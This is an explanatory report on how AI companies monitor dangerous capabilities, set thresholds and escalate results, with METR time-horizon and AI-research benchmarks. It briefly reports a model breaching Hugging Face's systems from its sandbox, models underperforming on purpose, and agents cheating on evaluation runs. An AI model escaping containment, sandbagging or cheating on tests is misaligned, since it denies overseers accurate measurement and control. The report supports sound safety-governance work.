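# From AI capability monitoring to executive decisions: indicators, thresholds and escalation in AI companies

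## What capability monitoring is meant to do

Capability monitoring is the testing of AI models for abilities that could cause severe harm, combined with a procedure for acting on the results. Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test their models during training and before release. They check whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or carry out AI research without human help. Dangerous abilities mostly develop alongside useful ones. A model that can find the fault in a medical researcher's experiment may be able to do the same for someone growing a pathogen, so the company measures how much help the model can give.

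For a measurement to lead to action, somebody has to decide beforehand which result would be alarming, who would be told and what that person could do. Several companies have written such rules into a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of capability to safeguards and decisions. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as encrypting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would need to run it) or filtering out questions about nerve agents.

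### From a test to a decision

The path from capability monitoring to an executive decision has five steps. A team tests the model and gets a measurement. The team uses the measurement in a capability indicator, a quantity that the company treats as evidence of what the model can do. It then compares the indicator with a threshold. If the indicator has crossed the threshold, the team escalates the result to people with more authority. A rule sets who must be told, how soon, and what they must decide. One of those people then makes the decision.

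Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let a company compare this year's model with last year's. Some benchmarks consist of questions. Others give tasks to an agent, an AI model that uses tools over many steps. For example, an agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. One indicator based on such tasks is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

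A model's test score depends a good deal on how much effort the testers put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the model. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) points out that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it under a different prompt, with more tools, or after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the test's solutions were in its training data.

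A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a company says it must have stronger safeguards or make some other decision. Companies usually define it in words that describe something nobody can test directly. Karnofsky observed that the decisive experiment for weapons would be to give novices basic equipment and the AI model and see whether they produced and released a weapon. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless stand-in or, much more cheaply, questions about chemistry and biology. Most of the tests in use when he wrote were the cheaper kind, and they were easier than the real task.

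A model that fails an easy test very probably cannot do the harder task, but passing does not show that a model can. Companies whose models are near a capability threshold therefore tend to report that they cannot rule the capability out, rather than that the model has it. The same uncertainty is the reason for alert thresholds, which some companies call early warning thresholds. An alert threshold is a lower level on a measurable indicator, and crossing it is a sign that the capability threshold may be near.

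### An invented example

Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can break into well-defended systems without human guidance. It cannot test this on real banks, so its security team has built 80 tasks, each a copy of an ordinary program with a flaw, and counts how many flaws an agent exploits unaided. The company's last model exploited 18 of the 80, or 22.5 per cent, which is below the alert threshold of 40 per cent.

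Two-thirds of the way through training, the new model solves 25 tasks, or 31 per cent, which would not lead anyone to escalate. The team then spends a week on elicitation, giving the agent better debugging tools and more time per task, and it solves 37, or 46 per cent. An engineer who suspects leakage finds write-ups of ten of the flaws online, old enough for the model to have trained on them. The agent had solved seven of those ten. Without those ten tasks, the score is 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent, which is still above the threshold.

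Under the company's rules, the head of safety must know within a day and the chief executive within three. The memo to the chief executive gives the score, the corrections, and a caveat that the model may be well short of the capability threshold, because the programs in the suite have weaker defences than a bank has. She can let training continue while outside specialists spend two weeks on a harder test. She can stop training until the security staff have moved the weights to tighter storage, which will take five weeks and make the company miss its autumn launch. Or she can let training continue but allow only the test team to use the model. The score does not determine which option is right, but reporting it now lets her choose while all three are still open.

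### Capability, alignment and incidents

A model's capabilities, or what it can do, differ from its propensities, or what it tends to do. Researchers study propensities under the heading of alignment, which concerns whether a model acts as its developers intend or deceives them, cheats on its tests or oversteps its permissions. A model may be able to sabotage a company's code but show no tendency to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for both kinds of evidence. A developer can begin to argue that its AI systems will not carry out disastrous sabotage by showing that they lack the ability. As that becomes harder to show, Anthropic expects the argument to rely on other things, including monitoring and evidence that the models lack the propensity.

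Incidents, which are things that have already gone wrong, can force a decision without any benchmark result. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had relied on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI then cut its research clusters off from the internet and extended monitoring to every internal use of its models with tools. Weeks later it restricted work on Astra, a model that had taken no part in the breach, in response to an indicator, namely results in cybersecurity tests.

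The categories overlap. If a model breaks out of its test environment, that is an incident, but it is also evidence about capability, because the model found a way out, and about alignment, because it used it. A company whose escalation rules mention only benchmark scores would have no rule for such a case.

### The first frameworks, 2023 and 2024

The idea behind the frameworks was developed in 2023. Karnofsky, who helped to develop it, calls it the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if necessary until they are. Part of the appeal was political. People who expected dangerous models soon could hope for protective measures soon, while people who expected such models late or never would concede little more than the cost of running tests.

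Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which are loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic acknowledged a gap in the analogy, because the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built, whereas the top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. It therefore defined only the next level up and promised to define each later level before reaching it.

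Under the policy, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed without improvements in method. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would raise real concern. The effective compute of a model that just missed the trigger could then grow at most fourfold before the next test, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern, provided that the estimate of six is right. Anthropic would pause training if a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready.

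A week later the evaluation group METR, then under the name ARC Evals, set out the general scheme in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A good policy, in its view, states:

- which observations would mean that further scaling is unsafe;
- which protections the company needs to contain the risk;
- how it will catch early warnings;
- whether it is prepared to pause if its protections fall behind;
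- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, worried that careful developers might slow down while careless ones went ahead, and was not sure that anyone could build tests that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The framework described the chain of command in more detail than METR's outline did. A Preparedness team would report monthly, an advisory group would weigh the evidence, the chief executive or a delegate would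 decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also planned to forecast risks, reasoning that measures such as hardened security need lead time, the interval between a warning and the model crossing the capability threshold.

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind. That September, Karnofsky counted only three relatively detailed ones, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind had not yet said which mitigations went with which level. By the end of 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such policies: those three plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

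The count of twelve policies somewhat overstates what the field has committed to. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. NVIDIA and Cohere wrote largely about risks specific to particular uses. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six more companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework.

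### Why autonomous AI research is on the list

METR lists models that do AI research, alongside pathogens and cyberattacks, among the three threats that the policies most often cover, although such a model is not itself a weapon. Six of the twelve companies name this threat in some form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.

The reasons for monitoring automated AI research have shifted a little over time. In 2023 Anthropic, guessing at what its fourth safety level might involve, worried that stolen weights from such a model would massively boost a malicious AI programme. OpenAI placed fully autonomous research at its critical level, giving the example of a model that finds and validates a twofold gain in computing efficiency by itself. It warned that such research "could set off an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing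 pace. Anthropic's current policy says that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly, which is probably the most useful reason for anyone designing a monitoring programme.

Faster AI progress leaves a company less time to prepare. Suppose a company expects a dangerous capability in twelve months and needs nine to harden its security. If AI then progresses at twice the rate the company assumed, the capability arrives in six months, three months before the security work is finished. All the other alert thresholds in the framework were set for the slower rate, so they also give half as much notice.

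Faster AI research may well also speed up defences that depend on writing software, but it is less likely to speed up hiring guards, moving hardware or passing a law. Anthropic counted on a similar effect when it announced its first policy, under which it could use the strongest models of one safety level to develop protections for the next.

This capability also differs from the others because the speed-up happens inside the company, when its own researchers use the model, so holding back a public release does little to prevent it.

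### What a company can decide

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company can respond in several ways, some of which burden it much more than others. The mildest is to test further, with a harder evaluation or outside evaluators, to check whether the first result was right. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for this while training was paused, and allowed the company to replace a test that turned out to be too cautious.

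Stronger security costs more and takes longer. OpenAI's early list included limiting access to a few named people and running the model only in restricted environments. Such measures overlap with restricted internal use, where the company limits what its own staff may do with the model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused any activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

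Delaying a release keeps the model away from outside users who might misuse it, but the company loses revenue and may lose its place in the market. OpenAI has delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Delay does not prevent someone from stealing the model, or the model from misbehaving inside the company. Pausing training goes further against those risks because it at least stops the model from growing more capable. In 2023 OpenAI described pausing as the last resort. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic's first policy went beyond pausing: if a model had already overshot the next safety level during training, the chief executive and the head of information security were to meet at once and consider deleting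 the weights.

Disclosure can accompany any of these. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and testing was still under way. Such early notice gives defenders time to prepare, but it may alarm the public about a model that later proves less capable.

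A company can also change its framework. OpenAI was rewriting its own that same month, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that in large part dated from 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy in under three years. Some of these changes reflect learning, because the first thresholds were guesses about systems that did not yet exist. But a company that changes a threshold just as its model reaches it may also be avoiding an expensive decision, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which is happening.

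## How a company runs its testing programme

At any one time, an AI company may have a flagship model in training, several experimental runs, a version that only its staff can use, and older models on sale. It can run automated benchmarks on any of them within days, but a close study of one model in one field may take weeks and need outside specialists. The testing team therefore has to decide which models to test, when to test them, and what result justifies a close study. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) covers all three decisions, but it is an industry body's description of its own members' practices and mostly lists things that developers may do.

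### Which models the team tests

Some companies with many research groups screen their training runs by the amount of computation used. They don't run capability tests on models below a cutoff unless the model is unusual in some other way, such as having been trained mainly on biological sequences. Above the cutoff, researchers and evaluators look for runs that may produce a jump in capability. Warning signs include a new architecture, a more efficient training method, or plans to place the model at the top of the product range.

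How early a company should test a model depends on the threat. An amateur who wants to make a weapon can do little with a model that only the company's staff can access, so tests for that kind of misuse can wait until shortly before release. But a foreign intelligence service could steal the model during training, and a model that acts on its own could do harm inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends earlier attention to autonomy, deception and any capabilities that would be especially useful to sophisticated attackers.

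Anthropic's written rules now require its risk reports, which set out its evidence and judgement on risk, to cover a model in internal use if the company decides that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already reported. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test automatically. For other models, the company judges what "significantly" means.

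### Tests at each stage of a model's life

Before training starts there is no model to test, so the team works from forecasts. If it expects a large jump in capability, it may work out how people could misuse the model and recommend precautions, such as changing the training data. OpenAI has proposed a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risk, like those that engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still writing the rules.

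During training, the team watches leading indicators, which are measurements that change before a dangerous ability appears. One is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity on scientific papers falls as the model learns the material, and the team can track it before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks. Some developers have begun to follow such figures on live dashboards. Nobody can yet reliably tell how much real-world ability an improvement in these figures represents, so the team looks for departures from the pattern set by earlier models. A sudden rise in ability calls for prompt investigation. A surprisingly low score may also need investigating, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

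Outsiders have also begun to examine models at this stage. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is to receive unreleased models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they will not replace the company's own capability tests.

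A company's staff are usually the first people to use a new model for real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore includes a review process before internal deployment. If early tests show a large jump in capability, a company can restrict the model to essential teams until safeguards and monitoring are in place.

Before release, the team should test the model that customers will get, or one very close to it. This is difficult when engineers are still changing the model and the tests take two weeks. Some developers are trying out testing a late checkpoint, then using automated measurements to confirm that the final version differs little from it. The Frontier Model Forum considers this method unreliable so far and advises caution about how much a model may change after the checkpoint. Other developers begin with a limited release to trusted partners while testing continues.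 This gives them time to react to harms that grow gradually, but helps little with sudden ones.

Testing continues after release because users find better prompts and build better tools, so a model may do things a few months later that nobody could get it to do at launch. Some developers leave a margin for these gains, treat a test result as valid for a limited time, or schedule a retest.

### The testing calendar at Anthropic and OpenAI

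Anthropic's first policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements made to a model after its main training. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving how they elicited the model's capabilities. It concluded that the three-month rule led teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

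Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has no compute trigger. Anthropic must instead publish a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood at most 30 days before publication. It must also do a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days from the finding to publish, so late testing also delays the deadline.

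Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI evaluates models during development and again before deployment. The company observed that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, and so release them more often. It therefore relies on automated evaluations that can keep up, and periodically checks these against deeper studies. The same observation is a reason not to use increases in compute as the only trigger for testing, since a company that waited for a fourfold increase could miss a large gain from a change that used little compute.

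The framework has two capability levels, which require testing at different times. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release, so OpenAI can wait to test for that level until shortly before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, so OpenAI has to test for that level while the model is still in training or internal use. OpenAI's August 2026 finding on Astra came from a few days of internal tests on an unreleased model and from expert assessments.

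Both companies' rules may change again soon. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Incidents are also becoming a formal reason to investigate, since OpenAI's September guidelines for continuing a training run cover the investigation of misalignment incidents.

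### From quick benchmarks to expert studies

Because detailed studies are slow, companies start with quick tests and go further only if the results warrant it. The Frontier Model Forum calls the quickest kind, which takes days, a relative capability assessment. The team runs the new model on automated benchmarks and compares its results with those of a model the company has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, for instance, it is unlikely to add to the biological risk, and the team can stop there.

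A model that outscores every earlier one needs closer consideration. If it is still far from a capability threshold, a modest gain is tolerable, because the model would remain far from the threshold even if the measurement error were large. Close to the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark may matter a great deal. Many developers therefore decide in advance that a fuller assessment will start after a set rise in scores or a set period of time, however distant the threshold seems. They may choose to give too many models this assessment, since an unnecessary assessment does less harm than a missed danger.

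The fuller study is often a bottleneck assessment. Specialists first identify what stops people from causing the harm today. If amateurs can't make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, for example, the team tests whether the model can help an amateur complete a laboratory protocol. If amateurs using the model still do much worse than experts on the key tasks, the bottleneck probably remains. For a model near a threshold, the study takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise new questions.

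A bottleneck assessment is reliable only if it tests the right bottleneck. A model that fails to come up with ideas for a new pathogen may still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. Testing models one at a time can also mislead, because an attacker might use one model for ideas and another to carry them out.

If no bottleneck remains, the team can run a threat simulation, which carries out much of the attack with harmless substitutes. In biology, one group of novices might attempt a series of laboratory tasks with the model while a second group uses ordinary online resources. The difference between the groups' results directly measures uplift, the gain from using AI. For cyberattacks, evaluators can ask a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a test network without human guidance.

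Threat simulations are the most realistic tests in use, but they can overstate or understate the danger. The organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find, so an attack may look easier than it is. With few participants, chance variation may hide a real effect. Because the studies are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running some of them periodically on representative models, not for every release. Companies can then use the results to learn what score on a cheaper test corresponds to success in a realistic setting.

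A tiered programme is weakest at the bottom tier of quick automated tests, because no specialist examines a model that those tests wrongly clear. OpenAI's periodic deeper studies partly address this, since they can reveal that the quick tests no longer measure the ability they are meant to measure.

### A template for companies behind the frontier

A smaller developer may need only the least expensive tier of tests for a while. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for such a company, with blanks to fill in. The company sets a general capability threshold, which is a list of scores on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, somewhat below the best results of early 2024. It also sets pre-hazard thresholds on benchmarks more directly related to the dangers. For example, the template lists scores on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols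 of 79 per cent for human experts and 57.4 per cent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, and the company enters its own, significantly lower limit.

A model needs no further assessment if it stays under every limit and has no special training on chemical or biological data. If it exceeds any limit, the full set of rules applies. Models have improved so much since 2024 that a fairly ordinary one would probably exceed a limit if a company adopted those reference scores today.

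While the company remains below the limits, it uses scaling laws to forecast when it will reach them. These laws are curves that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. The company gives the forecasts to its chief executive and consults an outside auditor every three to six months. The forecasts matter because the full rules are hard to adopt quickly.

Those rules include an early warning protocol. Before scaling up a leading model, the company must write a safety case showing that the next step will not take the model past a dangerous capability threshold without the right protections, and have a third party approve the case. The company repeats its full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities,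 it must halt further frontier development. This deadline prevents a company from using unfinished tests as a reason to keep training indefinitely. METR warns that this part of the template may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models.

### Setting the elicitation standard

An elicitation standard sets the testers' effort in advance so that scores from different teams are comparable. It has to state which tools the model may use, how much computing power and how many attempts it gets for each task, and whether the team will fine-tune it for the test.

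The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change a test result. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A company that gave last year's model one attempt and this year's model ten would record a large improvement even if the models were identical. The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Someone attacking a computer system can see whether an attempt has worked and try again, so repeated attempts are realistic, but a person following a laboratory protocol may need weeks and scarce materials to find out that the model was wrong.

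Companies also have to choose which attacker's effort their testers should match. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the effort a realistic adversary would make with the resources available to them. METR asks for more: the effort of a malicious actor who has the model's weights and code, which includes fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks. Many companies keep a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker would reach with a little work. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework says the team must either find a method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability.

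Anthropic once set its testing effort at 1 per cent of compute. In 2024 it replaced this figure with a requirement to match the expected efforts of adversaries, because it had found that specific methods go out of date as research advances. The newer rule is easier to adapt, but it is harder for an outsider to check than the 1 per cent figure because an adversary's likely effort is a matter of opinion. A company can limit its own discretion by writing down its methods, scoring rules and planned analysis before a test begins, but evaluators often discover the flaws in a new test only while running it.

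### What goes on the result sheet

The executive who makes the decision will probably not read the full technical report, so the team needs to put the essentials on a short result sheet. The invented company in the previous section had a corrected estimate of 43 per cent on 70 tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample of such flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 32 to 55 per cent. The alert threshold of 40 per cent lies inside that range, so the model has probably crossed it but may not have. The sheet should give the interval and the elicitation conditions next to the score.

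The chief executive also needs to know how far the model is from the capability threshold. METR suggests that companies publish hazardous capability indicators, which are their best estimates of how a model would score if it had reached that threshold. Suppose the invented company puts that score at 75 per cent. Its model is then 32 points short, or 20 points short at the top of the interval. The sheet should explain where the 75 came from, because it is largely expert judgement and an executive could easily mistake it for a measurement.

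The last item is the date by which she must decide, which she could not work out from the score and the threshold alone. Suppose training has seven weeks left when the result comes in, and the company wants the weights in tighter storage by the time it ends. The move takes five weeks, so she has two weeks to decide. If the memo takes three days to reach her and she then waits for the findings of a two-week outside test, she will get them three days too late to finish the move on time.

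## Benchmarks of agents and of autonomous research

The chief executive of the invented company could use its 80 tasks to judge how close one model was to one threshold, but not how fast the whole field was moving or whether a rival's model had already passed the same point. Companies therefore also watch indicators that outside groups measure across many companies' models. The best known is METR's time horizon. Others come from benchmarks of AI research, simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into, and indexes that combine many benchmarks into one score.

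### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) explains METR's method, which begins by timing people. The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

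Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

To test a model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first puts it in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent succeeds when it reaches a level that represents human performance. The runs should take about a day, but an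 evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks and reviewers have to check for runs in which the agent cheated.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled human needs for the task and *p* is the model's chance of completing it. The fit gives *h* and *β*. The 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The slope, *β*, describes how sharply success falls with each doubling of task length.

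A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and a slope (β) of 0.6 has an 80 per cent horizon of about 3.2 hours. When *p* is 0.8, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours, a factor of about 5. On the same curve, the model would complete about 92 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 64-hour tasks.

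The factor of 5 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. The horizon an executive should look at depends on the decision. An attacker who can keep retrying gets a lot of use out of a model that succeeds half the time. A research manager who wants to hand work to agents without checking it all needs at least the 80 per cent horizon, and may find one failure in five too many.

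The 50 and 80 per cent horizons can also change separately. If the next model had the same 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent but a slope of 1, its 80 per cent horizon would be 6.1 hours, almost twice the current model's. An executive who saw only the 50 per cent figure would miss this improvement.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR examined the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model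 may therefore reliably carry out a particular attack that would take a human much longer than the model's horizon, if the attack happens to suit its abilities.

The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so they are longer than an insider would need. Kwa and colleagues found that on real jobs from METR's own software, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. By that ratio, a two-hour task in the suite might take an insider 7 to 24 minutes.

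### From seconds to working days

The series now covers seven years. The first value below comes from Kwa and colleagues, and most of the later ones are rounded figures from Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
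| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The time horizons don't all come from the same set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the trend became steeper. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

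Several other estimates of the doubling time differ mainly in the period they cover. Kwa and colleagues calculated 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, but 143 days when they used only the models of 2024. They found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of real software repairs. For models since 2024, METR estimated 89 days on the new suite. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, described the current pace as about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 110 days, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of all computing power and could no longer expand so quickly.

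The doubling time an executive assumes determines how long she thinks she has to prepare. Suppose her company wants new safeguards before models can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, that is 3.4 doublings away. At 207 days per doubling she has 23 months, at 131 days she has 15, and at 89 days she has 10. The 207-day estimate rests on the most data, but that is a poor reason to plan on it, since much of the data describes models from before 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, one forecaster recalled making a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, when the record was about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks.

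That 12-hour figure is very uncertain because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. In May 2026 METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to tasks that take a working year but follows METR's rule of excluding models above 16 hours. The strongest models therefore don't affect a trend line that people use to predict the capabilities of later models.

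Raising the ceiling by timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a month-long task would cost about $25,000 in wages, and only about half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful attempts at each of fifty such tasks would cost about $7.5 million. METR has instead relied more on estimated human times. Of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, only five had measured times. In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks, again with estimated human times,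 and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Equal growth in the horizon may not mean equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and fast growth in the first range is a poor guide to growth in the second. Above half an hour, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, which is reassuring for estimates of current models' horizons.

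It is less certain how far the results apply to ordinary work, where goals are vague and nobody has written an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI to calculate the length of task at which agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he corrected for faulty tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. The difference between contractors and insiders could account for a factor of 5 to 18, so it probably explains much of the gap but not all.

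The trend in the time horizon is more reliable than its level. In a study of nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, METR found that horizons differed widely but grew at rates generally similar to those in software. An executive can therefore put more weight on a change in the growth rate than on the number of hours. The trend predicts a doubling every few months, so one more doubling is no reason to escalate. Two doublings in the time expected for one would be a reason, because plans based on the old rate would then be late.

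### Benchmarks of AI research

Most of METR's tasks are general software work. A company that wants to know whether its models could take over AI research needs tests that more closely resemble its researchers' work. The first generation of such tests appeared in late 2024 and early 2025.

METR's RE-Bench has seven tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of training code run faster or finding the best way to set up a model on a tight computing budget. For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. At launch in November 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts benefited more from extra time. They were slightly ahead at eight hours, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. METR now counts an RE-Bench task as solved if the agent matches the average human score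 after about eight hours. The model in the worked example, with its 16-hour horizon, would be expected to do that about 65 per cent of the time, so executives can no longer learn much about the newest models from this baseline.

OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model. The original Kaggle leaderboards serve as the human baseline. In October 2024 the best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9 per cent of the competitions. By the end of 2025 the best entries on MLE-bench's public leaderboard had medal-level scores in more than half. The competitions supply clear goals and prepared data, but much of the difficulty in real research lies in defining the goals and preparing the data.

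In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code itself. Graders divide the work into 8,316 small requirements. At release, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21 per cent of these by weight. On a subset of three papers, doctoral-level researchers reached 41 per cent after 48 hours of work. The papers are from 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them and on discussions of them.

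CORE-Bench sets a narrower task, in which the agent gets the code and data from a published paper and must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The correct answers come from running the code successfully, so there is no panel of human testers. The best agent completed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks in September 2024. Fifteen months later, in December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 95 per cent with corrected grading. The benchmark can still identify weak models, but it cannot distinguish between strong ones.

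#### Scores without a fixed maximum

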